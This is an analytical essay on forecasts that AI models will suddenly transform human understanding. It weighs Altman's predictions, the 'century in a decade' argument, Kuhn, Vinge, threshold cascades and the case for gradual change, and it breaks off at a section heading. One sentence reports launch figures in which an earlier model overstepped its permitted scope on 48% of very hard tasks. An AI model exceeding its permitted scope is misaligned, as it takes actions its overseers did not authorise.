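# Forecasts that new AI models will suddenly change human understanding

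## What the forecasts claim

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence predict that a coming AI model will, within months or a few years, change how people explain the world or see themselves. Heads of AI companies make many of these forecasts, and philosophers, psychiatrists and a former US secretary of state have made similar ones. Most recent forecasts concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, write computer code and do mathematics. The forecasters expect quite different things to change, though the word "understanding" covers all of them.

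Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, made a typical forecast on 17 October 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked him what would be special about GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. Altman said that GPT-3 gave the first glimmer of a machine passing "the spiritual Turing test". (The ordinary Turing test is whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's.) He said that GPT-5 gave the first glimmer of AI doing new science, in very small things such as a new idea or some useful help on a paper. He saw "a chance" that GPT-6 would make the leap in science that GPT-4 had made in conversation, "where 5 has these tiny glimmers and 6 can really do it" (transcript: Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

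This argument is an analogy in which one ability went from a glimmer to the real thing in a single step, so another might too. Altman did not estimate the probability or say what would count as "really" doing science. When Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do the morning after getting GPT-6, Altman suggested typing in the research questions they were stuck on, and said the model might suggest an idea or an experiment. He also said he would be very surprised if GPT-6 ended OpenAI's need for human experts with the intangible knowledge that goes into dealing with a foreign country.

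OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Whether the model met the previous year's forecast depends on how that forecast is scored. On 1 December 2026, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be smarter than anything else humanity knows of in the universe, and that they would help people extend knowledge and make scientific discoveries. The prediction is available in English only as a news agency's paraphrase, in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Moore (2026), *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, quotes some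 of Altman's own English, including the phrase "new renaissance".

凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：下一代AI模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”* (2026) carries a fuller version in Chinese translation, which contains two forecasts. Altman expects AI at the end of 2027 to do entirely different things from what it does now. He also expects people to realise during 2027 that anyone with a good idea and the skill to work with AI can build products and make remarkable scientific discoveries. The wording is less hedged than in 2025, having changed from "a chance" to what the next models "will" do.

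Five days later, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a longer interview with Altman. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026) quotes him in English as saying, "We are on the eve of the singularity." The singularity is a supposed point after which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Altman said a defining feature of the next generation of AI is that people will be able to combine it with huge computing power and some loop of incoming data to invent things nobody could have invented before. His examples included video games, new chips, space elevators and nanorobots. He thought the direction was certain but the order very hard to predict, so the absence of any one invention would not count against his forecast. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he also said he could no longer say with confidence what would happen even in 2029.

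These remarks concern what models can do and what people can make with them, which is not quite the same as understanding. Altman has noticed that other changes do not follow automatically. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 he admitted he had expected a quick upheaval in the software industry after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He still went through his own email by hand, although his company sells a tool that could do much of that work.

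A jump in what models can do is different from a jump in what is known, and both are different from a jump in what people understand. Suppose a new model can prove theorems that no earlier model could, which is a jump in capability. Suppose it then proves a famous conjecture and a computer checks every line. The conjecture is now known to be true, and mathematicians can build on it, but they may still have no idea why it is true. Understanding here means grasping why something is true well enough to explain it and to use it in new cases.

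### GPT-8 and the story of a discovery

Altman came closest to this stricter sense three weeks before the conversation with Cowen, when he was in Berlin on 24 September 2025 to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, the company's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked Altman to name his favourite book, then surprised him by bringing its author onto the screen from Oxford. The author was David Deutsch, the physicist who wrote *The Beginning of Infinity* and helped found the theory of quantum computing.

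Altman and Deutsch discussed how anyone could tell that a machine was generally intelligent. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman's example, in which GPT-8 works out quantum gravity in a few years. Physicists still lack this theory, which would fit gravity together with quantum mechanics. In the example, GPT-8 also "could tell you its story of how it did it", including the problems it had in mind and why it chose to work on that one. Altman asked whether that would be enough, and Deutsch agreed that it would.

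The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives Deutsch's reasons. He does not think we can test for general intelligence the way we test software. In his view, we know that people have it by telling their story, and the main part of that story is that they chose what to care about. He also holds that a scientist sees a problem, guesses at an explanation, then criticises and tests the guess, rather than extracting a theory from data. A machine that printed the right equations and nothing else would therefore fall short of the case Altman described, however useful the equations were.

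Some coverage turned this hypothetical into a prediction. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes Altman as suggesting that language models may solve quantum gravity in just a few years, but his sentence began with "if". Windows Central's reporter objected that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at much else. That is a fair criticism of the case as a test of *general* intelligence, but it matters less for human understanding. The model might also give a persuasive but false account of how it reached the result, or an accurate account too hard for any physicist to follow. Deutsch's standard settles how we should judge the machine, but physicists would still have to learn the theory.

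### Model generations and discontinuities

A model generation is a major new version of an AI model, usually one to which the developer gives a new number or name. The numbers in names like GPT-3, GPT-5 and GPT-8 look like measurements, and for some years they did track the size of the models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its first and largest phase of training would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations, but it used fewer than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

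Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, attributes the break to a change of method. OpenAI put its effort into post-training, the later phase in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from text. Epoch AI also notes that its comparison covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably used more computing power than GPT-4.5 if the experiments along the way are included.

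Naming a model is a separate decision from improving it, so large improvements could arrive without a new whole number in the name. Kantrowitz (2025), *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*, discusses a long interview Altman gave in December 2025. Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* quotes him as saying in that interview, "I don't know when we'll call a model GPT-6." He also promised significant gains over GPT-5.2, then the current model, within about three months.

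When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The size of the improvement depends on the measure. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. The score on a test of operating a computer rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, and the time per task fell by nearly half. On a test with very hard or impossible tasks, the rate at which the model overstepped its permitted scope fell from 48% to zero.

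All this weakens any forecast that "GPT-6" will be able to do a particular thing. The developer can hold the number back until it has a model that seems to deserve it, and then the forecast comes true partly because of the name. A forecast that gave a date and a measured ability would be harder to manipulate. In December 2026 Altman spoke, in the agency's paraphrase, of "the next class of models", which is even less specific than a version number.

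A new generation of models brings a sudden change, or discontinuity, if the change is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time that has passed. If scores on a test have been rising by 10 points a year and a new model arrives six months after the last one, a rise of 5 points is on trend. A rise of 40 points would be four years of progress in half a year, which puts the model 3.5 years ahead of the trend.

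Smooth progress can still feel sudden. If a company improves its models steadily but releases one only every two years, its customers get two years of progress in a day, and people's beliefs about the technology may well jump. A real jump in some specialised ability can also go unnoticed by almost everyone.

### Four claims about understanding

The most common claim, which Altman made in October 2025, is that models will produce new facts and proofs. OpenAI's launch page already credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Such results answer questions people had already asked, in terms they already used. A mathematician can learn that a conjecture is true without revising any basic category, though the proof may contain ideas that do require such revision.

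A bolder claim is that models will supply new concepts. Philosophers use the term conceptual change for a change in the basic categories people think with, rather than the addition of new facts. The standard example is general relativity. Physicists had described gravity as a force that pulled bodies together, but after Einstein they described it as the curvature of space and time, and questions that had made sense before no longer did. Altman told Deutsch that this theory was perhaps the most beautiful thing humanity had ever figured out, then picked a problem of the same order for GPT-8. He comes closest to claiming that models will supply new concepts, although he put it as a hypothetical and set no date.

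Altman and Deutsch may disagree about how such a theory could come about. If theories begin with someone seeing a problem and choosing to care about it, more computing power will not produce one until a machine can do that. Altman's remarks about huge computing power and a loop of data suggest he is betting that guessing and testing on a large enough scale will produce one anyway. A model that produced a fruitful concept nobody had asked for would be strong evidence for Altman's view.

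A third group of writers expects a new view of what humans and minds are. A well-known earlier version of this idea appears in Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis*, which describes three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed human beings among the animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis taught that the conscious self is not master in its own house. The list flatters Freud by placing his work beside that of Copernicus and Darwin. It also gives little support to forecasts of sudden change, since Copernicus published in 1543 and his theory took generations to gain acceptance.

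In his 2024 essay *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton calls AI a "Copernican trauma" in the making, because it shows that intelligence is not what it feels like from the inside and does not belong to humans alone. A model can have this effect without discovering anything, if people take it seriously as something that thinks.

*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes what such a change might be like for those who live through it. Pollak and Morrin are psychiatric researchers, and Shanahan is a computer scientist. What they call philosophical vertigo has three parts: ontological shock, which they define as a rapid and often radical reassessment of what kinds of things exist; a loss of agreement on who or what counts as a reliable source; and a pervasive feeling that everything is urgent because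 something huge is about to happen. Long conversations with a chatbot can lead to vertigo, but so can headlines, advertisements and other people's arguments, even in households that have never used a chatbot.

Pollak and colleagues suggest that language models may disturb people because the models are half familiar, which leads people to describe them with words like "believes" and "wants" that may or may not fit. If so, a much more capable model need not be much more disturbing. The paper uses "vertigo" to mean a loss of stable ground rather than a clear change of belief, and suggests that the many very confident opinions about AI may be one of its symptoms. Much of this is hypothesis. Pollak and colleagues treat clinical cases of delusion involving chatbots as the visible extreme of something milder and more widespread, but only surveys of ordinary people could establish that.

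The last claim, by contrast, is that people may come to live by results that nobody can follow. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, once head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher argued this in *The Age of AI* (2021). One of their examples is the antibiotic halicin. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on some two thousand molecules, then used it to search a much larger library for one that would kill bacteria. The model found halicin using patterns that the researchers could not fully describe. Gizmodo's *Thinking, As We Know It, May Cease to Exist* quotes the book's general conclusion that when AI predicts events and decides what to do, "the role of human reason will change". Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher add that the growing amount of information may make contemplation harder and therefore rarer.

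One objection is that people have always relied on things they did not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Kissinger and his co-authors could reply that aspirin was an exception in a field that experts otherwise understood. Kissinger and his co-authors feared that such gaps in understanding would become normal, and someone could in principle measure how common they are.

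### Whose understanding, and how fast

The forecasts differ in whom they cover. Altman's 2025 forecast was about scientists, while the December 2026 one included anyone with a good idea. Kissinger and his co-authors worried about institutions and whole societies. Pollak and colleagues include people who never use AI. A proof can transform the work of forty number theorists without affecting hospitals, courts or voters, so a forecast that does not name its group is very hard to prove wrong.

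What counts as sudden depends on whose understanding is changing. Specialists can take in a new result within months, but a new concept ordinarily takes a decade or more to get into lectures and textbooks. Public beliefs about large questions drift partly because older people die and younger people hold different views, so a sudden change in those beliefs would have to come from individuals changing their minds, not from this turnover.

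Any cut-off is a matter of judgment, and it is useful only if chosen in advance. Forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for rules, set beforehand, that determine which observations would make a forecast right or wrong. None of the forecasts above came with any. The table proposes some, with cut-offs that a reader could reasonably change.

| Claim | Proponent | Whose understanding | What would count as abrupt | What would show it |
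|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts and proofs | Altman | Specialists | Several years' worth of results, at the earlier rate, within one year | A model solves most of a list of open problems that specialists drew up beforehand |
| New concepts | Altman, as a hypothetical | Specialists, then students | Less than five years from first publication to everyday use in the field | Specialists, working without the model, use the concept on problems it never treated |
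| A new view of humans and minds | Bratton | The public | A large shift within two years | The same people change their answers to the same questions, and the change lasts |
| Loss of understanding | Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher | Institutions | The share of unexplained results in use doubles within five years | Auditors ask for the reasons behind decisions and find nobody who can give them |

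One event can count towards more than one row. Suppose a model proves an important theorem in ten thousand pages and a computer confirms the proof. That would immediately support the first claim. If engineers start to rely on the theorem while no mathematician can explain why it holds, the event would also support the last claim. If someone later finds an idea in the proof that students can learn and use elsewhere, the proof would become evidence for new concepts too, perhaps many years after the model was retired.

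## Arguments for sudden and for gradual change

Altman based his forecast for GPT-6 on an analogy with an earlier model. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a quantitative argument to conclude that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless the world agrees to slow AI development. MacAskill is a philosopher, and both work at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

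### A century in a decade

The argument for sudden change starts from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally able copies each year, which is growth of 2,400%, about 600 times the human rate.

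Growth like this can produce a sudden change even if AI stays on its trend. Suppose AI systems do a thousandth as much research as all human researchers together, and their output grows 25-fold a year. After one year they do 2.5% as much as people, which few outsiders would notice. After two years they do about 62% as much, and after three almost 16 times as much. By then the world's total research effort is far above its own earlier trend, which makes the change a discontinuity.

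The calculation works only if AI systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. If one copy of a system cannot finish a project, a million copies may not finish it either. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach this point within two decades, and perhaps within one. Mathematics has advanced quickly since then. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November 2026, including a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. The proof is settled, but thinking alone cannot show whether the framework matches the physical world.

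Doubling research effort yields less than double the progress. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and people working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard economic model of growth. They find that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold in that time, nearly doubling every year.

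By a rough calculation, making a century's worth of discoveries in a decade would take at least 500 times today's research effort. At 4% a year, human effort would grow about fifty-fold in a century, and all of that growth would be needed to maintain today's pace because discoveries keep getting harder. Moving ten times faster would take at least ten times as much effort again.

The projected growth in AI research effort looks more than sufficient. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and AI systems do not speed up their own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which AI effort could reach by growing 2.5-fold a year. They also give roughly even odds that a loop in which AI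 improves the software that runs AI would keep accelerating, but their conclusion does not depend on such a loop.

The argument could therefore hold even if the growth rates were badly wrong. Its definition of "effort" is more open to challenge. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. Remote researchers cannot culture cells or make a five-year drug trial end sooner. If a tenth of a project's time goes to steps that thinking cannot shorten, unlimited thinking makes the project at most ten times faster, which is just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If those steps take a fifth of the time, the limit is fivefold and the century of progress takes at least twenty years.

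MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a lack of progress in medicine and particle physics. They also expect researchers to use abundant AI labour to design far better experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. Better experiments could well save a great deal of time. The argument about averages is harder to accept, because fields depend on one another, and a decade that produced a century's worth of mathematics but no new medicine would not much resemble the last hundred years.

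### People awake for an hour and forty minutes

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century's progress with a list of developments from 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, the structure of DNA, computers, the atomic bomb, decolonisation, feminism and existentialism. They ask the reader to imagine all of these happening in the ten years after 1925. At that pace, the atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

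The calculation does not support everything on the list. Research effort produces theories and machines, but decolonisation and feminism also required millions of people to change their minds and then their laws. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people do not speed up along with technology, so they offer a second thought experiment in which technology advances at its real historical pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day.

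This is a good reason to expect disorientation but not understanding, which takes people time. If discoveries arrive ten times as fast and people learn at the old rate, the share that anyone grasps falls to a tenth of what it was. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill said he already could not read a hundredth of what he would like to read. He compared living through an even faster decade to being a medieval king who has to replace bows and arrows with atomic weapons while taking in that his god does not exist and that he is descended from monkeys. The king has plenty of new facts, but his experience is closer to ontological shock than to understanding.

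*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that recent proofs about the Riemann hypothesis and the equations of fluid flow depend on software checks, and that one mathematician does not yet fully understand his own proof, by his own account.

People could still understand more than before, even if they understood a smaller share of what was known. A physicist with time to study ten new results a year can choose better ones from a thousand than from a hundred. AI tutors might also help people learn faster, but people would have to learn ten times faster to keep pace with such an increase in results. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting to prepare years ahead because human knowledge and beliefs may not adapt in time.

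### Forecasting beyond the singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought this event, which he called the Singularity, would pose a problem beyond lack of time because it would be a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

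Vinge began with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living creatures, while people can test them in imagination, thousands of times faster. He argued that a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to notice the consequence, because their job was to describe the future in detail and they kept running into "an opaque wall". As for what would happen a month or two after such a machine appeared, he wrote that he had "only analogies to point to".

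He then described at some length the future he had called unknowable. Minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. People might die out, or might live much as animals now live among people. But if we must discard our models of the world, we should also discard the comparison with animals, which is one of those models. The same problem arises for anyone who calls the future unknowable and then describes it, as Altman does with space elevators and nanorobots.

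A weaker claim, that some outcomes can be predicted even when the details cannot, avoids the contradiction. A chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger program without being able to predict its moves, because chess has fixed rules and a known goal. Physical laws and competition might make a few things about superhuman AI predictable in the same way, and Vinge relies on competition when he argues that no government could prevent such AI. Nothing comparable determines what people will understand afterwards. An unforeseeable future might contain a golden age of physics or a population that has stopped asking why anything works, so calling the future unforeseeable does not make either more likely.

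Vinge did make one related prediction that could be checked, that radical ideas would become commonplace faster and faster as the Singularity approached. He recalled that new ideas took decades to enter the culture when he began writing. By 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that his imagination might just be fading with age.

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that this 1990s dream of a sudden break still shapes the debate. Its origins in science fiction may help explain why so many people in the industry expect such a break by default, though those origins do not make the idea false.

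### Scientific revolutions

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the best-known account of how a science changes its basic categories. Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, argued that most of the time scientists do "normal science", using a shared paradigm (a set of theories, methods and model solutions) to solve puzzles that they expect to have answers. Some results, which he called anomalies, don't fit the paradigm. If anomalies accumulate in important areas, the field may enter a crisis, and a revolution follows when its members adopt a new paradigm.

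Kuhn held that the old and new paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them point by point. Scientists on the two sides disagree about which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. They also use the same words for different things. For example, the total mass of a system never changes in Newton's physics, but in Einstein's it falls when the system gives off energy. A follower of Newton may therefore not realize that a follower of Einstein means something different by "mass".

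By this standard, the recent results in mathematics look like normal science done at extraordinary speed. Solving a famous puzzle can take great originality, but it doesn't change the terms in which the puzzle is posed. OpenAI released more than 300 results in October 2026, and the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) writes in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He still calls the results an achievement without qualification.

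AI models could also find many measurements that disagree with theory, for example by searching old observations. Such anomalies alone rarely lead scientists to abandon a theory. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, but they kept the theory for more than fifty years, until Einstein offered a replacement.

One reason to doubt that a language model could propose the replacement itself is that it learns from text that people wrote in the old categories. This objection is not decisive, because Einstein also learned the old physics before he proposed a replacement. A model that tests its guesses against calculations or experiments also has a source of ideas besides human writing.

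A new theory becomes a revolution in Kuhn's sense only when a community of scientists works with it. Students learn a paradigm mainly by solving its standard problems until they begin to see new problems in the same way. Kuhn later argued that people can learn a language even if it can't be fully translated into their own. If an AI model produced concepts that physicists couldn't fully translate into familiar terms, even a clever summary would leave out the important part, and physicists would have to spend months or years working with the concepts themselves.

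The philosopher Donald Davidson objected in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that Kuhn used ordinary modern language to describe the supposedly incomparable ideas of past scientists. Vinge's wall raises a similar difficulty, since Vinge, like Kuhn, describes at length something he says lies outside our terms. If Davidson is right, any new concept we could recognise as a concept must overlap heavily with those we already have. A discovery by AI would then be less alien than Kuhn's account suggests, and people could learn it faster.

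### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Groups can change much faster than this when their members' actions depend on what other members do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 have joined.

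If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot stops at one. The two crowds differ in only one of their 100 members, but Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko credit him with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed.

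Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has joined so far, a share F(r) will have joined after the next round, and the process stops once F(r) equals r. Granovetter applied this to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the average. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2.

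The table applies the same rule to two crowds on either side of that point, rounding to whole people.

| Round | Joined, with a spread of 12 | Joined, with a spread of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

After six rounds, ten people in the second crowd have joined, at one or two a round, and an observer might reasonably predict that a few more will. Five rounds later almost everyone has joined. Predicting this would require knowing everyone's threshold quite precisely, and even that would not be enough if chance decided who turned up. Granovetter calculated that if a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and each crowd is a random sample of 100 people, more than half of the crowds will have at most one rioter.

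The economist Timur Kuran added a reason why nobody knows the thresholds. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people often hide their real opinions when honesty would mean losing friends, work or safety. He called this preference falsification. Each person sees the others conforming and overestimates their loyalty, so a government that most people privately dislike can look secure until a few open protests make honesty less risky. Kuran cited a survey from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

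Opinions about AI may contain this kind of hidden agreement. Some people may privately suspect that chatbots have minds but keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Some scientists may rely on models more than they admit, while some employees praise tools they consider useless. The release of a new model could set off a cascade, because everyone hears about it at once and knows that others have heard. The same release could also have no effect if a few people's thresholds were slightly higher. A forecaster can therefore say that a sudden change is possible, and perhaps estimate how likely it is over ten years, but has little basis for tying it to a particular model or month.

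These cascades are also changes in what people do or say. Watching 99 colleagues adopt a theory may persuade the hundredth to adopt it, but won't help that person understand why it is true. If many people suddenly told pollsters that machines can think, then on Kuran's account they may have thought so for years. Anonymous surveys before and after a model's release could help show whether people had changed their minds or had become more willing to say what they already thought.

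### The case for gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case against expecting a sudden break. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have major effects. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) compares the scale of the change to that of the industrial revolution.

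In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to society into stages and gives an example of each. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Early adopters then use such products to make simple apps, and people adapt what they do to the new possibilities only after that. A new generation of models improves the invention at once, but the later stages depend on customers, managers, regulators and teachers. Similarly, factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the factories around the motors, which took decades.

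The argument applies especially to scientific understanding. Suppose physicists would need five years to find a new theory, two to test it, three to bring it into graduate courses and another five to bring it to undergraduates. If an AI model finds the theory in an afternoon, the total falls from fifteen years to ten, which is a large gain, but testing and teaching the theory still take ten years. Diet research is even harder to speed up. MacAskill himself told 80,000 Hours that an ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would take seventy years, however clever its designers.

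Narayanan and Kapoor's latest joint statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), from 10 November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will mainly set the pace at which society changes. They criticise AI company heads who predict a compressed century for treating these human and organisational limits as irrelevant. They criticise people who treat the limits as permanent almost as strongly. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know how trials could become faster.

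Kapoor and colleagues also question whether success in mathematics will carry over to research in general. They see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If those papers begin to pass, one of the main reasons to doubt that AI can do nearly all of a researcher's thinking will be gone.

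Narayanan grants that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. The framework therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely such a discontinuity is. But he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because putting a technology to use still takes time.

The case for gradual change is weaker where few steps separate a model's output from an accepted result. Mathematics has changed so fast because a computer can check a proof without a regulator's permission. Slow adoption also offers little protection against ontological shock, since a headline can unsettle people who have never used the product it describes. Gradual change is therefore most likely in what institutions do and what students learn, and least likely in what mathematicians know to be true.

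A separate argument for gradual change is that new ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping progress steady for a century takes about 200 times as much research effort, and compressing the century into a decade takes at least 2,000 times as much. That is well above the 600 MacAskill and Moorhouse start from, but below the 10,000 they allow for. The difficulty of finding new ideas therefore does not defeat their argument alone, but slow experiments and fields that have to wait for one another could.

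History offers some support for gradual change too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) examines seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed each one. Seven cases cannot show that societies will also absorb AI, and absorbing writing took centuries. Makrehchi also proposes a test that is more useful for the present. If law, education and labour markets adapt to AI within years, that points to continuity, and if AI overwhelms them within months, that points to a break.

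### Where the two camps differ

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that the dispute over AI's future is mostly not about AI. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and contrast them with a looser group of sceptics. The two camps disagree on three questions that knowing how a language model works does not settle: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate, hold steady or stall.

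The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about whether technological progress will stay exponential. Kurzweil holds that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but that new technologies take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. Modis thinks overall progress is a single S-curve. When Modis pressed him, Kurzweil answered that they disagreed only about how long the levelling off would take. Modis's S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini report that it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

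Early data cannot easily distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. In the usual formula for an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90% as fast as on a pure exponential, and ordinary noise in the data can hide the difference. The bend may not be obvious until the curve is close to halfway up, and nobody knows beforehand where the ceiling is.

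Fisher and Severini go a little too far when they suggest that such questions may never have full answers. One of them, whether machines can settle famous open problems in mathematics, has been answered since they wrote in January 2025. Researchers can also measure how quickly trials run and how long a department takes to teach a new theory. The choice of time frame is harder to settle with evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil draws a line from the Big Bang to the 2040s and beyond. Both could accept the same measurements without changing their minds.

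## What a forecaster's word is worth as evidence

Few people can inspect an unreleased AI model or check how fast AI research is growing, so most judge forecasts partly by who makes them. When the head of an AI company says that the next model will change everything, a listener can treat the statement as testimony. Its value as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were false.

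The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a forecaster's statement counts as evidence. It is the probability that the forecaster would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose companies release 1,000 models and 100 of them change everything. Before anyone makes a forecast, a given model has a 10% chance of being one of the 100. An enthusiastic forecaster announces a revolution for 90% of the models that bring one and 60% of those that don't. A more sparing forecaster does so for 30% and 5%, respectively.

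| Speaker | Right announcements | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 90 | 540 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Sparing | 30 | 45 | 6 | 40% |

The enthusiast makes 630 announcements and is right in 90 of them, so an announcement raises the probability that a model is important only from 10% to about 14%. The enthusiast's silence would lower it to less than 3%. The sparing speaker misses 70 of the 100 important models, but an announcement from this speaker raises the probability to 40%. Multiplying odds gives the same answer. The sparing speaker is six times as likely to announce an important model as an unimportant one, so an announcement changes the odds from 1 to 9 (10%) to 6 to 9 (40%).

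Nobody knows these percentages for a real speaker, but past forecasts give some idea of them. A listener who guesses them even roughly has to think about false alarms, which are easy to forget when the speaker is impressive.

### Inside knowledge

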